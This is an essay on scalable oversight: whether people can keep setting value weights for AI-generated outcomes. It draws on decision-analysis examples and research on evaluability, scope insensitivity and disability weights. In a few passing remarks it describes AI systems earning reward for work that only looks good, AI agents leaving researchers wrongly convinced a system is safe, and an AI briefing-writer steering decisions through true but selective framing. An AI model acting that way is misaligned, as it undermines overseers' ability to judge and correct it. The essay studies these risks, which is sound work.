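# Can people keep setting the value weights when AI systems produce outcomes too complex to grasp?

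## What value weights are, and why people are expected to set them

A value weight is a number for how much one kind of consequence counts against the others when someone chooses between options. Suppose a health ministry is comparing two hospital plans and cares about deaths averted, cost and patients' privacy. Neither plan is likely to be best on all three, so somebody has to decide how much money or privacy the ministry would give up to avert a death. Decision analysts, who study how to make such choices systematically, have long asked their clients for these numbers. Value weights are now also used in work on overseeing artificial intelligence. One proposal splits every evaluation between AI systems, which supply the facts about what an option is or will lead to, and people, who set how much each consequence matters.

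The proposal belongs to scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI assistance so that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. (Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the name "amplified oversight".) People need these methods because much of AI training rewards whatever human raters judge to be good. Raters who can no longer assess an output may reward work that only looks good, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

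In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. One was 199 pages long. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), expected verification to take years. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

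If every proof in the release turns out to be right, that settles much or all of the factual side, but not how much the release is worth. Leech and colleagues rate the 199-page result, on the Riemann zeta function, as unprecedented in significance if true and as having no practical use at all. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists, have argued since 1979 that a theorem earns belief only once mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the whole release industrial pollution. A certificate for every line would presumably not change their minds, because they put most of the weight on human understanding and very little on the stock of true theorems. Leech and colleagues also count 90 of the "top 500" open problems among the apparent solutions, but AI systems drew up that ranking, so they had already made part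 of the value judgment.

### The additive value model

Suppose an AI system has designed two hospital plans, A and B, and forecast the results of each. The outcomes differ in ways that someone cares about, called attributes, which here are deaths averted, cost and privacy. For each attribute, the ministry sets a range from the worst level it will consider to the best. The range for deaths averted runs from 0 to 100, and the range for cost runs from £200 million down to £100 million. A function v_k turns the level x_k that a plan reaches on attribute k into a score between 0 (the worst end of the range) and 1 (the best end). Plan A averts 90 deaths and costs £170 million, so it scores 0.9 on deaths averted and 0.3 on cost. Plan B averts 60 deaths and costs £130 million, so it scores 0.6 and 0.7. The weight w_k is how much a move across the whole range of attribute k counts relative to such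 moves on the other attributes. By convention, the weights add up to 1.

The additive value model scores an outcome x by multiplying each weight by the matching score and summing over all attributes:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

| Attribute | Plan A | Plan B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
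| Privacy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With the first set of weights, plan A scores 0.54 + 0.075 + 0.06 = 0.675 and plan B scores 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.12 = 0.655, so A wins. With the second set, B wins by 0.67 to 0.62. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so an overseer who had checked all of them would still need the weights to know which plan to build.

The model also shows which disagreements matter. B beats A by 0.4 on both cost and privacy, so the split between those two weights doesn't affect the verdict. A's lead is 0.7 times the weight on lives, minus 0.4, which is positive only when that weight exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. Two officials who agree on the weight for lives will therefore reach the same verdict even if they disagree about cost and privacy.

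A weight has meaning only in relation to its range, though people often misread it as a statement of general importance ("lives are 60% of what matters"). Under the first set of weights, going from 0 to 100 deaths averted is worth 2.4 times as much as going from £200 million to £100 million. If value rises evenly along both ranges, the first set prices an averted death at £2.4 million and the second at about £1.7 million. Many people who would happily write down 0.6 or 0.5 would hesitate over either price.

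Besides setting the weights, someone has to choose the attributes and the shape of each v_k, which determines, for example, whether the last ten deaths averted count for as much as the first ten. Adding up the weighted values also assumes preference independence, which means that the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose an official would give up a lot of privacy to save money when the hospital is losing many patients, but very little when it is not. Her preferences violate this condition, so no set of weights in an additive model can represent them.

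### The hope

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put the idea into the title of a 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. An Ethereum Foundation staff member describes a related scheme in a post on *Distilled Human Judgment*. In the post's example, a teacher grades 100 of 1,000 assignments, and AI models grade the rest, using her grades as a guide. The Foundation has run competitions that follow this pattern to divide money among open-source software projects.

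In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes fact-based decisions from judgement-based ones. If an AI system read cancer tests better than a doctor, he would choose the AI system without hesitation. He expects such tasks to develop as chess did, where people were best at first, then a person paired with a computer, and now a computer alone. He does not expect this for questions such as what immigration policy is proper, or how to weigh one neighbour's right to music against another's right to quiet, because no fact answers them. For these, people would work out the rules, and machines would apply them and send hard cases back to people.

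Put as premises, the hope runs like this:

1. Values belong to people. No fact about a hospital settles how much privacy an averted death is worth, so the answer has to come from those whose values are at stake.
2. Weights are few. The plan may fill thousands of pages, while the person judging it needs one number per attribute.
3. People can set weights once and reuse them. The numbers that chose between A and B will also choose among the next thousand plans.

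If all of this holds, AI work can become arbitrarily long and difficult without making the human job any harder, which explains the appeal of dividing the work this way.

The third premise has an arithmetical problem. More capable systems will produce new options, and new options widen the ranges. Suppose later hospital plans cost anything from £50 million to £250 million and the ministry widens its cost range to fit. Plan A now scores 0.4 on cost and plan B scores 0.6. If the ministry keeps the second set of weights, under which it preferred B, A now scores 0.65 overall and B scores 0.64. The ranking has reversed, although neither the plans nor anybody's values have changed. To correct this, the ministry can double the weight on cost relative to the others, since the range now covers twice as much money, and then scale all the weights so that they again add up to 1. B then leads by 0.63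 to 0.59. This correction is mechanical as long as every million pounds counts the same. If it doesn't, somebody has to make a new judgement about cost levels that nobody considered when setting the original weights.

Weights are also harder to reuse because human values keep evolving, so the weights go out of date. Jain and colleagues, who support the proposal, give this evolution as a reason to keep people involved, and it is a good one.

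As for the second premise, even a small number of choices may be more than people will make. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* reports that in February 2026 Buterin proposed personal AI agents, trained on their users' past behaviour, to vote on their users' behalf in online organisations that members govern by ballot, partly to address low turnout. The post comes from a rival voting project, so it should be treated with some care. If its account is right, members had the power to decide, but many were not using it.

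### Does authority over values bring accuracy about them?

The first premise is the safest if it means only that values belong to people. But the proposal also needs the closely related claim that people are the best judges of their values. Jain and colleagues make that claim explicitly. In their own fact-checking experiment, the AI rater was the better judge overall, but they hold that on human preferences people are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans (including AI)".

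An official can have the final say over value weights and still misstate her own values. A weight of 0.25 on cost is a report that she would accept certain exchanges of money for lives or privacy and refuse others, and she may be mistaken about which ones she would accept. The claim that her weights are accurate by definition presumably rests on her own preference being the standard, as it is when a patient refuses an operation, so that nothing outside her could show her to be wrong. But if she writes 0.25 today and 0.35 next month, having learned nothing in between, a definition that made both weights accurate would make the word "accurate" meaningless. She still has the authority to set the weights, but she may lack a reliable way of putting her values into numbers.

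*Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on justice and large language models, argues that preferences are evidence relevant to alignment, not its final standard. Preferences can contradict each other, rest on misinformation, shift with the wording of a question, or reflect an adaptation to oppressive conditions. A commenter on Schneier's essay wrote that the human answer often depends on whether it comes before or after lunch. Jain and colleagues remark, a few paragraphs after their claim about definitions, that there may currently be no good way to collect reliable reference answers on moral reasoning. Moral questions differ from personal preferences, but the remark is in some tension with the idea that human answers are correct by definition.

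A weaker claim of theirs still holds. They doubt that AI systems could work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. That makes people indispensable to the procedure, but it does not show how well they will do their part, and one would expect them to find it hardest in new situations. The same applies to Schneier's arrangement, in which machines handle the routine cases and people handle the hard ones.

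The people setting the weights may disagree with each other. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer can conceal clusters of judgement that rest on incompatible values. In the hospital example, if half of a committee holds the first set of weights and half holds the second, the average weight on lives is 0.55. This is below 0.57, so the committee builds plan B. Half of its members would have built plan A, but the average doesn't show this split.

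### The objection

The case against the division of labour is that people can't set meaningful weights for outcomes they don't understand. A weight is how much one change is worth in terms of another, so setting one means comparing outcomes, which requires understanding them. Human understanding has limits, and AI systems will sooner or later produce outcomes beyond them. People could still write down numbers, and the model would still use them to rank the outcomes, but the numbers would no longer reflect what people think of those outcomes.

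The argument applies even if AI systems are honest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about factual judgements. It argues that if AI agents take over AI safety research, they could leave researchers convinced that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Similarly, a perfectly truthful forecast could still leave an overseer with meaningless value weights. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, has also argued that human judgement may fail in circumstances very different from those that shaped it.

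*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a related view and lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. Limited attention and limited expertise mainly affect factual judgements, where AI assistance is the obvious remedy. The other three are biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, and limited counterfactual reasoning (thinking through what would have happened otherwise). These also strongly affect value judgements, so leaving the facts to AI does not resolve them.

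The weak step in the objection, to my eye the only one a defender can seriously attack, is the claim that comparing requires understanding.

A patient can choose sensibly between two operations without knowing any surgery, provided she knows the odds of survival, the pain and the recovery time for each. The additive model similarly reduces a thousand pages of detail to a handful of attribute levels. Someone who defends this approach can therefore accept that nobody will understand the whole outcome and argue that nobody needs to. That argument works if the listed attributes capture everything the person would care about and she understands what each level means. An official can easily understand "ninety deaths averted", but it is less clear what she takes in when she reads that a plan scores 0.4 on privacy.

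### Four tests of competence

It is hard to measure how well people set weights, because there are no correct answers to check against. Researchers can still look for signs that a person's stated weights reflect values she holds, and four of these signs don't require an outside standard of what is good.

Stability over time is the simplest. Suppose the official gives her weights in March and again in April, and learns nothing new in between. If her weight on lives drops from 0.6 to 0.5, she builds plan A in March and plan B in April. It would not count against her if she changed her weights after learning something new.

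Agreement between elicitation methods, the procedures for getting weights from people, also matters. One method asks her to divide 100 points among the three ranges. Another shows her pairs of plans, asks which she prefers, and calculates the weights that would produce those choices. If one method gives a weight above 0.57 and the other a weight below it, whoever chooses the method also determines the choice of hospital.

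Accurate self-report concerns whether an official knows how she makes decisions. To test this, the researcher finds the weights that best reproduce a series of her past decisions and compares them with the weights she believes she used. The test matters for oversight because if she misdescribes how she decides, any AI system that acts on her stated weights will rely on the same mistaken description.

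Endorsement after reflection requires more than consistency. The researcher shows the official what her weights imply, for instance that she has priced an averted death at £2.4 million, presents the case for other figures, and checks whether she stands by her own. She may revise her weights and still pass if she keeps defending the revised ones against further objections. This test can identify someone who knows her weights and applies them consistently over time, but would reject them on a second look. It is also the easiest of the four tests to corrupt, because somebody has to choose which implications and arguments she sees.

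## Understanding an outcome well enough to value it

Before an official can put a price on a loss of privacy, she needs to get some sense from a description of how bad the loss is. She can fail to do this even if every stated fact is true and she understands every word. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. He knows exactly how much $50 is, but if he doesn't know what rooms usually cost in that country, he can't tell whether the price is good.

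### Levels without a reference point

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a given level is without a comparison. He predicted that such an attribute would have little influence when people judge one option at a time, because every level would seem roughly neutral. When people see two options side by side, they can at least tell which is better on that attribute, so it has more influence. If a second attribute is easy to evaluate and favours the other option, people's preference can reverse between separate and side-by-side judgements.

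To test this, Hsee asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and all of them stated the yearly salary they would pay. Hsee and colleagues give the averages:

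| | 70 programs, grades 3.0 | 10 programs, grades 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates seen | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate seen | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was at their own university, but had little idea how many KY programs counted as a lot. The experienced candidate's $2,000 lead in the first row could be due to chance, but the reversal as a whole is very unlikely to be.

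Students who saw only one candidate may still have thought experience was important. In the additive value model, their v_k for experience was nearly flat, so 10 programs and 70 programs both scored near the middle. A flat v_k adds the same amount to every option's score, so its weight can't affect the ranking, however large it is. Suppose the official in the hospital example holds the second set of weights, under which plan B beats plan A by 0.67 to 0.62. She reads about the plans on different days, has no idea what a privacy score of 0.4 or 0.8 amounts to, and treats both as 0.5. Plan A now beats plan B by 0.64 to 0.61, because privacy no longer affects her decision even though her weights haven't changed.

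A small amount of information can prevent this. In another experiment, Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion (a measure of sound quality) of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%, which is worse. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 to $204), while those who saw only one offered more if it was the one with the larger capacity ($256 to $212). Hsee told other students that distortion in most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students offered more for the player with better sound whether they saw both ($222 to $186) or only one ($222 to $177).

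This is encouraging, because the additive model requires a stated range for every attribute anyway. But the students had not learned what a distortion of 0.01% sounds like. When Hsee asked how good an idea they had of the distortion level, their average answer rose only from 1.98 to 2.53 on a four-point scale, compared with about 3.2 for disc capacity. They could place the number within its range and paid accordingly, which made their answers consistent, but they still did not know whether they would ever hear the difference.

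Explaining only some of an outcome's attributes can distort how people value it. Hsee described two televisions to 98 students by two ratings, "clarity" and "warranty". Students evaluated the sets either one at a time or together. When he told them only that higher ratings were better, the set with the higher clarity rating did at least as well as the other in both conditions. He then explained that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months, but left clarity unexplained. Students who saw one set at a time now tended to offer more for the one with the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the one with the higher clarity rating. An overseer who has a feel for deaths and costs in pounds but not for a privacy score is in a similar position.

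Judging options side by side clearly helps people value some outcomes, but it may mislead them about others. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Nobody who saw both sets could defend that ranking. Hsee and colleagues also describe an experiment on a dispute between neighbours, in which 75% of participants who compared two settlements preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When participants rated one settlement at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Comparing the settlements draws attention to the extra $100, but a participant would have to live with only one of them, and might mind the inequality more than the missing money.

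The choice between these two modes also arises when human raters judge outputs for AI training. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda calls for experiments on whether small changes in the inputs to an oversight procedure produce drastically different results. Showing a person one option instead of two is such a change. The agenda's section on systematic human error covers outputs whose quality is knowable in theory, so a researcher can identify which judgement was mistaken, but nobody can do that for the neighbours' settlement.

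### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Numbers of deaths may be no easier to judge than harmonic distortion, even though everyone knows what a death is. The best-known evidence for this comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The research was on contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay for something that has no market price.

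*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of people at two shopping malls about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, and oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. Each person read that about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds had died in one year, then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year to prevent such deaths. The questionnaires differed only in the number of deaths and the percentage of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl it represented.

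| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's waterfowl, as worded | Mean payment | Median payment | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

Economists call this pattern, in which the stated value hardly changes with the amount of the good, scope insensitivity. The first group's mean comes to 4 cents per bird and the third group's to less than a twentieth of a cent. An AI system that took its weight on birds from the first group would therefore value each bird about 90 times as highly as one that took it from the third. Individual answers varied so much that the survey could have missed a modest difference. The true gap between the first and third groups could be as large as about $37, which would still be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many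 birds.

People can reasonably offer less than a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds. Household budgets are limited, and the first few thousand birds might matter most to someone who mainly wants the ponds covered. The three bird counts were very different, but the questionnaire also gave them as percentages of the population, all of them small, which may have made the disasters seem more alike. Still, William Desvousges writes in the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass what he considered a simple test. A companion survey on small and large oil spills gave similar results.

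Researchers still dispute what these results imply about contingent valuation in general. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that practitioners accept that a survey can produce insensitive answers but deny that a well-designed one must. Such answers can arise when respondents treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger, doubt that anyone would provide it, or reject the researcher's distinctions. For example, if a programme buys a habitat to protect two endangered species, and three others live there too, a sensible respondent may pay for all five. Carson cites more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, as evidence that insensitivity is not inherent in the method. He also re-examined the graph behind an often-repeated claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to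 protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. By his reading, they would pay about 50% more.

An expert panel that advised the US government on such surveys required a scope test, partly because of the bird survey. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, note that economists often treat sensitivity to scope as necessary for validity. The test shows only that willingness to pay rises by a statistically significant amount when people are offered more of a good. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, objected that a significant increase may still be far too small, and they found only three studies where its size could be assessed. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critique had misinterpreted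 their study. In a related exchange, Whitehead (2024) conceded one mistake and contested eleven others.

I think Carson's side has the stronger argument, that people can respond to quantity. But setting a value weight requires judging how much more a larger quantity is worth, and the scope tests give little reason to think people can do that.

Kevin Boyle, one of the economists behind the bird survey, writes in his 2010 foreword that respondents who see a single quantity face a harder task than shoppers, who can compare alternatives. This fits Hsee's findings. Many economists have since turned to choice experiments, which show each respondent several levels of the good. Boyle cites one comparison in which this made answers more sensitive to scope, but also evidence that choice experiments may overstate what people would actually pay even more than the older surveys do.

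### Rating illnesses one has never had

Health valuation is the part of ordinary policy that most resembles the overseer's problem. Health ministries need numbers for how bad it is to be blind or in constant pain, and most of the people who supply those numbers have neither condition. Researchers can compare these numbers with those given by people who live with the condition, a comparison the bird survey lacked.

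Patients usually rate life with their condition higher than the public does, though the size of the gap varies and some studies find none. One explanation is that patients adapt by learning new skills and finding new things to enjoy, while a healthy person may imagine the first month of blindness and not the tenth year. Another is that healthy people focus on what would change. Someone who reads "cannot walk" thinks of stairs and forgets the meals, friends and television programmes that would stay the same. A healthy reader may also fill the gaps in a brief description with something worse than the typical case. The two groups may also use the scale differently, so that a patient who rates her health at 8 out of 10 may mean "for someone of my age with this illness".

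These explanations affect the question of who should set the weights differently. If the public's focus is too narrow, its ratings contain an error that a better description might correct. If the groups use the scale differently, they may not disagree. Adaptation is the hardest case, since some patients adapt by giving up ambitions they would take back if they could. A high rating from such a patient is good evidence about her present life, but weaker evidence that the loss was small.

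One response is to base disability weights on patients' reports. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, did this with reports from 29,770 injured people. The patients described their health on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that covers mobility and pain, among other things. But the values that turn a completed EQ-5D into a single score usually come from surveys of the public. In those cases, the public still does much of the valuing, even though patients describe their own health.

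### The disability-weight surveys

The most favourable evidence comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm from illnesses and injuries around the world. It uses disability weights, which run from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). With a weight of 0.3, ten years with a condition count as three lost years of healthy life. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts produced the first large set in 1996 by evaluating 483 health states. Critics objected to relying on so few experts, and the later revisions use answers from over 60,000 members of the public.

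The surveys covered adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania, Hungary, Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States, along with anyone who joined an open internet survey. As *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* explains, respondents read about two hypothetical people in different states of health and said which one was healthier. The descriptions are short and in lay terms. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* points out that they leave out the name of the disease, so that one description of blindness can serve for blindness from diabetes and from stroke. The researchers derived weights for 235 health states from many such answers.

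Each answer gives only the order of two states, so a standard statistical model estimates the distance between them from how often people disagree. If respondents split evenly over which person is healthier, the two states are about equally severe. If 69% choose the first person, the model puts the states half a unit apart, and if 84% do, a whole unit apart, where a unit is the typical scatter in people's judgements of a pair. With enough overlapping pairs, the model can place all the states on one line, even though no respondent has seen more than a few of them.

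Many of Hsee's students failed when they had to judge something on its own. This method avoids that step because every question is a side-by-side comparison, so nobody has to say how bad deafness is in isolation. The results were fairly similar across very different countries. In the first round, each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or above with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. That is more agreement than one might expect from people mostly judging health states they have never been in, and it counts against the view that such judgements are noise.

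Agreement between respondents is weaker evidence that their judgements are accurate. A large sample averages out errors in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. If people in Peru and Sweden both think of the stairs and forget the friends, their answers will agree. Respondents also judged who was healthier, which is a different question from whose life was worse. Someone could sensibly call an infertile woman perfectly healthy and still think her loss is terrible.

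The paired comparisons also don't determine where full health and death belong on the line. To settle this, the first round asked internet respondents the much harder question of how programmes that save lives compare with programmes that prevent illness. Most of the respondents in the household surveys therefore helped to order the states but not to fix how bad any of them is relative to death.

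The weights also depend on whom researchers ask and how. About half of the 60,000 respondents came from a survey in four European countries, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015). Other researchers have built national sets. For example, *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan about 231 health states. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) found that the existing sets differed in their panels, in how they described health states and in how they elicited values. Several more had appeared by the time of a second review, *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* (Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues, 2022).

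### Putting an outcome into familiar terms

A stated range, a second option for comparison and a plain description of an illness all put an outcome in terms people can judge. The same methods could help an overseer. Suppose a privacy score of 0.4 means that outsiders see the records of 3,000 of a hospital group's 500,000 patients each year. A translator could offer a case (a man reads his neighbour's psychiatric notes), a comparison (twice as many patients as now) or a reference level (the best hospitals keep the number below 500). The overseer would understand any of these better than "0.4", and could sensibly say how much she minds.

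But the same 3,000 patients can also be described as "about eight patients every day" or "0.6% of patients". Both descriptions are true, and I expect the first would make most officials give privacy more weight than the second would.

Hsee and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score on an invented exam. Some students learned only that the average score was 1,250. Others learned only that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400. A third group learned neither. The average and the range could both be true of the same exam.

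| What the students learned | Rating for a score of 1,200 | Rating for a score of 1,400 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| The average | 4.71 | 6.84 | 2.13 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.98 | 8.30 | 4.32 |

The same 200 points on the exam were worth about twice as much to students who knew the range as to those who knew the average. Suppose an admissions officer adds the exam rating to an interview rating, with equal weights, and the applicant who scored 1,200 did better in the interview by 3 points. That applicant gets the place if the officer's briefing includes the average, but loses it to the other applicant if the briefing includes the range instead. Whoever writes the briefing, which may well be an AI system, therefore decides who gets the place without stating anything false or changing the official weights.

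Familiarity partly protects people from being influenced by the stated range. Hsee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changing the range affected only judgements of unfamiliar things. An official who has run hospital budgets for years will probably not be swayed by a different cost range. But people most need translation for the attributes they know least.

Giving the official every useful reference point at once would help, but somebody still has to decide whether the range covers the plans being considered, all hospitals in the country or everything technically possible. The bird survey gave respondents both a count and a percentage, and nobody can tell from the answers which one they used.

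A better safeguard might be to give different true translations to different officials and see whether their judgements agree. If they do, the choice of translation matters little. If they don't, the officials may have no settled view of the attribute and may be forming one from what they have just read. Health researchers can also compare the public's reaction to a description with the reports of people who live with the condition, but this check isn't possible for an outcome that nobody has experienced.

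## Stating how much one thing is worth in terms of another

An official who knows what each level of an attribute amounts to still has to say how much of one attribute she would give up for another. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from familiar choices, such as renting a home or deciding which of two patients should get a kidney.

### Four ways to ask for a weight

Direct rating is the quickest elicitation method. The official scores the importance of each attribute, or divides 100 points among the attributes. She can do either without thinking about their ranges.

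In swing weighting, the official imagines the worst plan the ministry would consider, which averts no deaths, costs £200 million and has the worst privacy. She then picks the one attribute she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. Suppose she picks deaths averted. She gives that swing, from 0 to 100 deaths, a score of 100 points. She thinks cutting the cost to £100 million would be 60% as valuable, so she gives cost 60 points, and she gives privacy 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and plan B wins. If she had given cost 42 points and privacy 25, the weights would have been about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and plan A would have won.

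Trade-off questions are used to find the point at which someone is indifferent between two options. For example, an official might compare a plan that costs £100 million and averts no deaths with one that costs £200 million and offers the same privacy. She is asked how many deaths the more expensive plan must avert for her to find the two equally good. If she says 60, the weight on cost is 60% of the weight on lives. If she says 42, it is 42%. The question makes the price of an averted death explicit, which makes it harder to answer carelessly and less pleasant to answer.

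The fourth method infers the weights from the official's choices between pairs of plans. A common statistical model for this, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the odds of choosing A over B depend on how far apart their scores are:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β₁(v₁(A) − v₁(B)) + … + βₙ(vₙ(A) − vₙ(B))

The weights are the β's scaled to add up to 1, and the overall size of the β's reflects how consistently she chooses. Suppose the β's are 5 for lives, 3 for cost and 2 for privacy. For plans A and B the right-hand side is 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −0.5, so she picks A about 38% of the time, even though her weights never change and favour B. If B's total score were 0.3 higher than A's, instead of 0.05, she would pick A only about 5% of the time. Someone with fixed weights will therefore often change her answer when two options have close scores, which matters when interpreting evidence on whether people's weights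 are stable.

### Do people know their own weights?

An influential view in psychology is that people mostly don't know what influences their judgments. According to *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), people in studies that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977 could not accurately report what had influenced their opinion of a film or their choice of socks. On this view, people who explain a choice are largely guessing, much as an onlooker would.

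*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reported much more favourable results. Of the 1,144 participants in its five studies, 723 made choices of their own, each choosing 100 times between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of the studies used hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another used real films, described by ratings of plot, dialogue and so on, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that questions about it would follow. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the 100 choices.

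| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in step with her fitted ones. The researchers also described the home-rental task to 147 people who study or work on decision-making, and asked them to guess the average correlation. The mean guess was 0.44, and only three people guessed 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with guesses averaging 0.32.

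The other 421 participants were observers, who each saw all the choices one person had made in the earlier studies and tried to work out that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people know something about their own weights that an observer with the same record of choices does not. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably comes from direct introspection, though they can't rule out that people relied on memories or on theories about themselves ("I'm the kind of person who would really hate a small home").

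Only 40% of the participants who made choices used the full weighing rule that the additive model describes. Of the others, some chose by a single attribute, some treated every attribute they cared about as equally important, and some looked only at which option was better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. About half the participants in the two home-rental studies used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect correlation. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, as the table shows, so they don't account for the result. But it is hard to get weights from them. A person who picks homes by size alone may know her rule perfectly, but that rule doesn't determine how much size she would give up for a better kitchen.

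Reported weights can also correlate highly with fitted weights and still give the wrong verdict. If someone reports exactly half the fitted weight on every attribute, the correlation is still 1. In the hospital example, the verdict depends on whether the weight on lives is above or below 0.57, so an official could put the three attributes in the right order, with roughly the right spacing, and still be on the wrong side of that threshold. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect in some people to worse than chance in others. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how introspective people considered themselves, so a ministry could not find officials with good self-knowledge by asking them.

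Morris and colleagues blame the much worse results of older studies on the methods used. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s who compared stated with actual weights assumed that everybody used the full weighing rule. That assumption gives the wrong fitted weights for someone who takes a shortcut, so an accurate report can look like a mistake. The samples were also mostly small groups of undergraduates, and their choices had no consequences.

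The findings probably differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, shoppers tended to pick the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, and none mentioned position as a reason. Participants in the 2025 studies saw a table listing every attribute, and position in the table varied at random. Both findings can be true if people know fairly well how much they care about the attributes on a form but know little about how the form itself affects them.

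### Stated weights against fitted weights

Cash and Oppenheimer's method, the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, needs far fewer choices, which they hope makes people less tired and less inclined to take shortcuts. In one study, 239 people chose 14 times among three homes described by six attributes, such as commuting time, mortgage and school quality. They then stated what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. The weight fitted to their choices was the difference in value between an attribute's best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those differences for all six attributes, so it was a value weight over a stated range. Participants repeated the exercise with different homes 24 to 48 hours later.

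On average, the stated weights correlated at 0.76 between the two days, while the fitted weights correlated at only 0.47. On each day, the stated weights correlated with the fitted ones at a little over 0.5. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated these correlations across people, one attribute at a time, to see, for example, whether the people who say they care most about schools also give schools the most weight in their choices. The figures are not comparable with those from the 100-choice studies, which compare nine weights within one person.

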